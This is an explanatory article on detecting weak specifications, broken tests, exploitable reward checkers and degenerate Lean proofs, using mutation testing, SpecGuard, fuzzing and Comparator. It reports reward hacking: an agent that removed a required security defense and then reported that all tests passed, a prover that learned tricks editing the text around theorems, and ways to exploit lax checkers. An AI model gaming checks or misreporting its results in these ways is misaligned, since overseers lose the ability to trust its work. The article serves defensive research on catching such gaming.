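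Theorem statements allow a similar test. *Lean-GAP* (2026) uses text searches and simple queries to look for eleven suspicious patterns. In one, the conclusion is just True. In another, the central concept is defined as True, so the theorem looks normal but has no content. In a third, the theorem states only that some x exists, with no condition on x. DeepSeek-R1 tended to use True as the conclusion, while GPT-5 more often wrote empty existence claims, so a list of patterns based on one model's mistakes may miss another's.

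Any fixed list of candidates will miss some degenerate solutions. These three candidates all fail a sorting specification that requires only ordered output of the right length, but a program that copies the first element into every position still passes.

### Mutating a correct program

Mutation testing generates its own bad candidates by making small changes to a correct program. It then checks whether the specification excludes the changed versions, called mutants. A mutant is "killed" if the specification excludes it and "survives" if it satisfies the specification.

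Take a program that finds the whole-number square root of n, the largest r whose square is at most n:

```
r := 0
while (r + 1)² <= n:
    r := r + 1
return r
```

The input n is a whole number, 0 or greater. The first draft of the specification requires only r ≥ 0. The second adds r² ≤ n, and the third also adds n < (r + 1)². The table follows seven mutants, counting one as killed if its output breaks the specification for at least one n:

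| Change to the program | r ≥ 0 | Adding r² ≤ n | Adding n < (r + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0 | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Return n | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Start with r = 1 | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Loop while r² ≤ n | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Loop while (r + 1)² < n | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| Return −r | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Loop while (r + 1)² < n + 1 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
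| **Survivors** | **6 of 7** | **3 of 7** | **1 of 7** |

The second draft halves the number of survivors but still allows the shortcut of returning 0, and the proof is still one step, since 0 ≤ n. If the author had added n < (r + 1)² first, returning 0 would have failed immediately, but returning n would have survived.

The last mutant survives every draft because it behaves exactly like the original program. For whole numbers, being less than n + 1 is the same as being at most n. Harmless mutants like this are the method's main drawback, because someone has to work out which survivors matter.

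Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, measured the time needed to find weak specifications by mutation testing. Their tool generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, taking an average of 22 minutes per program. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. The researchers then inspected 284 survivors in 24 randomly chosen files, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were harmless, 77 pointed to a weak specification, and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from five specifications, or about one weak specification for every 241 lines of code.

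Three of the five specifications allowed an empty list as the result. One of these was for a program meant to return the elements that two arrays share. It required every element in the result to be in both arrays, but did not require the result to include every shared element. A fourth specification allowed a method for inserting a value into a search tree to leave the tree unchanged. Testing with do-nothing programs, which takes much less work, would probably have exposed these four. Beyond those, mutation found a fifth, which allowed a sum of common divisors to leave some of them out.

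The 82% figure may make the specifications look stronger than they are. Dafny can reject a mutant because its loop invariants no longer fit the changed code, even if the postcondition would allow the mutant's output. Like *SpecRL*, *Spec-Harness* (2026) avoids this by testing postconditions directly on wrong outputs. It uses up to five wrong outputs for each correct one. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) similarly counts a postcondition as complete only if it accepts the correct program's behavior and rejects that of faulty versions.

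All these methods need a correct program, or at least some correct outputs, so they cannot test the specification of a problem that nobody has solved.

### Requiring a single right answer

Killing every mutant on a list does not show that the specification excludes every wrong program. A proof that it allows only one output per input does, provided that the one output is the right one:

Pre(n) and Post(n, r) and Post(n, s) → r = s

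The final square-root specification passes this test. Suppose r and s both satisfy it and r is smaller. Then r + 1 ≤ s, so (r + 1)² ≤ s² ≤ n. But the specification also requires n < (r + 1)², a contradiction. Any program that satisfies the specification must therefore return the square root.

The uniqueness proof has to come with a proof that some output satisfies the postcondition. Otherwise the postcondition `false` would pass, because no output satisfies it, so there can't be two different outputs that do.

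Many good specifications fail this test because they allow more than one correct answer. An exam timetable can have thousands of acceptable solutions, and two routes can be equally short. Forcing a single answer would exclude good solutions and make the search harder for no benefit. The test also doesn't check how a program gets its answer, so the leaking Farm-area specification would pass it.

A language model can do a rougher version of this screening for large collections of tasks. The Dafny training experiment used one to filter out leaking and unfaithful specifications.

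### Proving that a task is broken

A coding agent usually gets a description of the task and a set of tests. If they contradict each other, the agent can pass the tests only by violating the description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives an example in which someone had corrupted a test in a web framework. An agent removed a security defense that the description required it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

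SpecGuard tries to prove a conflict between a task's description and its tests before an agent starts work. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program for the intended behavior. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean's kernel compares them. In one task, years should have four digits, but the corrupted test expects year 1 to appear as "001". The Lean program returns "0001", so any program that agrees with it must fail the test.

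Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of conflicts with a Lean proof, 51.1%. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the tasks directly, by a majority vote of five answers:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks: conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
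| Broken tasks: declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Broken tasks: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks: declared broken | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

With the same model, SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than direct judgment and raised more false alarms. Its advantage is that it returned "inconclusive" for most of the conflicts it missed, while direct judgment labeled them sound. If a user held back the inconclusive tasks as well as the ones it flagged, SpecGuard would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. Some inconclusive results are correct, because 51 of the corrupted tests concerned behavior not covered in the description.

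SpecGuard found nine of the 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub, eight of them with a Lean proof. It classified one task as sound and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

The certificates themselves can be degenerate. A Lean expert examined 60 of them and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one case, a plotting library's corrupted test required an error where the description called for none. The verdict that the test was broken was right only by luck, because the proof did not use what the test required and would have "shown" that any test was broken.

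SpecGuard also checks only for tasks that are impossible to do honestly. It misses tests that are too weak, because they do not contradict the description, and a shortcut such as the empty list still passes them.

### Attacking the reward checker

Training rewards often come from a short program that extracts an answer and compares it with the right one. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tests such checkers by fuzzing, or feeding them many awkward inputs to find faults. Ray gives each wrong answer to both the checker and a stricter one. If only the stricter one rejects it, a model could learn to exploit the difference.

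Ray wrote three checkers with common mistakes. The mathematics checker took the first number in the response as the answer, and it accepted 83% of the wrong answers. The tool-call checker, which checked little more than whether the required fields were present, accepted 87%. The code checker ran only the visible tests and also passed a program that merely printed the expected text. It accepted 56% of the wrong answers, while the stricter versions of all three checkers accepted none.

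Adding one check at a time showed which ones reduced false acceptances. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics checker's false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Rejecting contradictory final answers then made no difference, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest. The code checker's false acceptances fell from 55% to 26% when it stopped accepting printed text, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

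A searcher can find these faults without seeing the checker's code. In Ray's fixed pool of responses, random trials found an exploit in the mathematics checker within two attempts 94 times out of 100, and always within four.

These percentages measure faults that Ray planted, so they don't show how often real checkers fail. To measure that, Ray also tested some existing tools. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but wasn't marked as the final answer. Whether accepting these is a fault depends on what the designer wants to count as an answer. A stricter checker built on the SymPy algebra library accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read fewer of the responses.

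A third tool, jsonschema, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it could not read any of the 80 it received. A checker that rejects everything never accepts a shortcut, so a fuzzing report should also show how many correct answers the checker accepts. Fuzzing covers only the tricks its author thought to generate.

### Rechecking an accepted proof

After a search has returned a Lean proof, the remaining risks are that the prover changed the question or fooled the checker. In its instructions for validating proofs, Lean puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Each check in the table is more demanding than the one before:

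| Check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the axioms | Finds unfinished steps and unproved assumptions, including those in earlier results | Altered definitions, and theorems that code has inserted without a kernel check |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that changes what the statement means or attacks the computer |
| Comparator | Compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy | A mistake in the trusted copy, or a kernel fault |
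| Comparator with a second kernel | Catches faults that affect only one kernel | A fault in both kernels, or a proof that exploits a different fault in each |

An ordinary Lean proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. Listing them takes one command.

The user can lock the statement by writing it in a separate file that the prover cannot change. Lean's *Comparator* builds this file and the submitted proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. It then checks that every definition the theorem relies on is the same in both, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Most of the tricks that LongCat-Flash-Prover learned depended on editing the text around the theorem, so Comparator should stop them.

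Running nanoda as well helps guard against kernel faults like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Independent kernels also help find new faults, because if two disagree, at least one is wrong (Lean, 2026, presentation).

Rechecking a proof takes little computation compared with finding one. Lean's Kernel Arena tests and times the available kernels. In late November 2026, the official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the fastest independent kernel needed 63 seconds. The official kernel rechecked a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations in 11.2 minutes. It also correctly classified all 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs in the test suite, but several other kernels accepted at least one invalid proof.

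Inconvenience is a bigger drawback. Comparator's guarantee holds only if nobody has compiled the submitted proof on the same machine before, because malicious code could have altered the trusted statement. But people normally compile a proof many times while writing it, as Boris Alexeev pointed out in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive. Tools that compare statements also sometimes reject a proof over a tiny difference in wording, as Jason Rute warned in another thread there.

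Comparator also can't rule out uninformative answers to questions with a blank to fill in, like the library's version of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. Lean therefore requires a person or another program to inspect such answers.

### Surprisingly short proofs

When a hard problem suddenly has a very short proof, the statement should be reread before the proof is accepted. This would have helped with Erdős problem 124, where the proof was short because the question was the easy version. Checking for suspiciously short proofs takes almost no effort, and it works even if nobody has guessed in advance what the fault might be.

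It will sometimes be wrong. A single counterexample can settle a famous conjecture, and checking it may take only a few lines.

More seriously, many degenerate solutions, such as the sorting program that drops duplicates, have long proofs. Deriving a contradiction from the faulty Fresnel theorem takes real analysis, because a prover has to show where infinitely many zeros lie. A prover that has learned to fool reviewers could also add thousands of unnecessary lines. And nobody knows how long the proof of an unsolved problem should be, so only extreme cases will look odd.

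Length can draw attention to a proof, but somebody still has to judge it, and language models have not been reliable judges. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of proofs, one valid and one invalid in each pair. A model scored a point only if it chose the valid proof whichever order the two appeared in. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 59.8%, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 9.4%. Newer models may well do better, but this task is easier in one way than finding a degenerate proof, because each invalid proof contains a mistake that Lean or a simple format check would catch. The paper describes rewards from proof assistants as "perfectly accurate", but the LongCat-Flash-Prover training run shows they are not.

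### Can any test show that a specification matches the intent?

The tests done before the search all compare one formal object with another. A mutation test compares a specification with a program, and SpecGuard compares a specification with translated tests. If both objects contain the same misunderstanding, the comparison won't reveal it. No formal test can compare the specification directly with what the user wanted, because that is not a formal object.

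In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, raises a related objection to a proposal to prove AI systems safe using a formal model of the world and a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong, but still considers formal verification a useful part of a broader set of methods.

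Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that replacing one problem with another is useful if the new one is easier. Few people can check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement fits on one line. If the theorem is in Lean, the kernel checks the proof and a person has to check only that the statement is right. Mathematicians now work this way on major results. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI fully formalized its September results in Lean, and that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on a variant of the Navier–Stokes equations because the Lean check had not finished.

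Miranda concedes that checking the statement is "still not trivial". The person checking it must also read every definition it depends on. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to some other statement. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its versions of several famous theorems, but for a theorem that isn't in Mathlib, the guidelines require an expert to confirm the translation. The audit found misstatements even in Google DeepMind's library.

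Language models also make mistakes when they read statements. Mei and Douglas tested GPT-5.5 on three collections of labeled translations, and 4% to 16% of the statements it accepted were wrong. They then added other checks. In one, a model translates the Lean statement back into English and another model compares the result with the source. This reduced the error rate to 2% to 9%, but the combined method flagged 15% to 45% of the correct statements.

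Formal tests can still reveal mistakes in what the user asked for. One source in Mei and Douglas's data stated that a certain error in approximating a function is at most C|z|², for some constant C. The Lean translation was faithful, and every language-model judge accepted it. A numerical test found that for the function e^z the error is |z|, which is larger than C|z|² when z is close enough to zero. This showed that the source's author could not have meant the claim as written, though it did not show what the author had meant.

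Comparing independently written specifications of the same request also helps. Biyani and Dvijotham had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 187 small programming tasks, and Lean proved 180 of them equivalent to specifications people had written. Such agreement makes a slip unlikely, though both writers may have misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

Miranda's reply is strongest when the statement is much shorter than the proof and uses definitions that many people have already checked. It is weaker for software, where a specification can be nearly as long as the program. SpecGuard's specification for reading dates in web traffic ran to 192 lines. It is weakest for claims about the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Checking that statement would mean checking a formal model of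 human biology, and nobody knows enough to write one.
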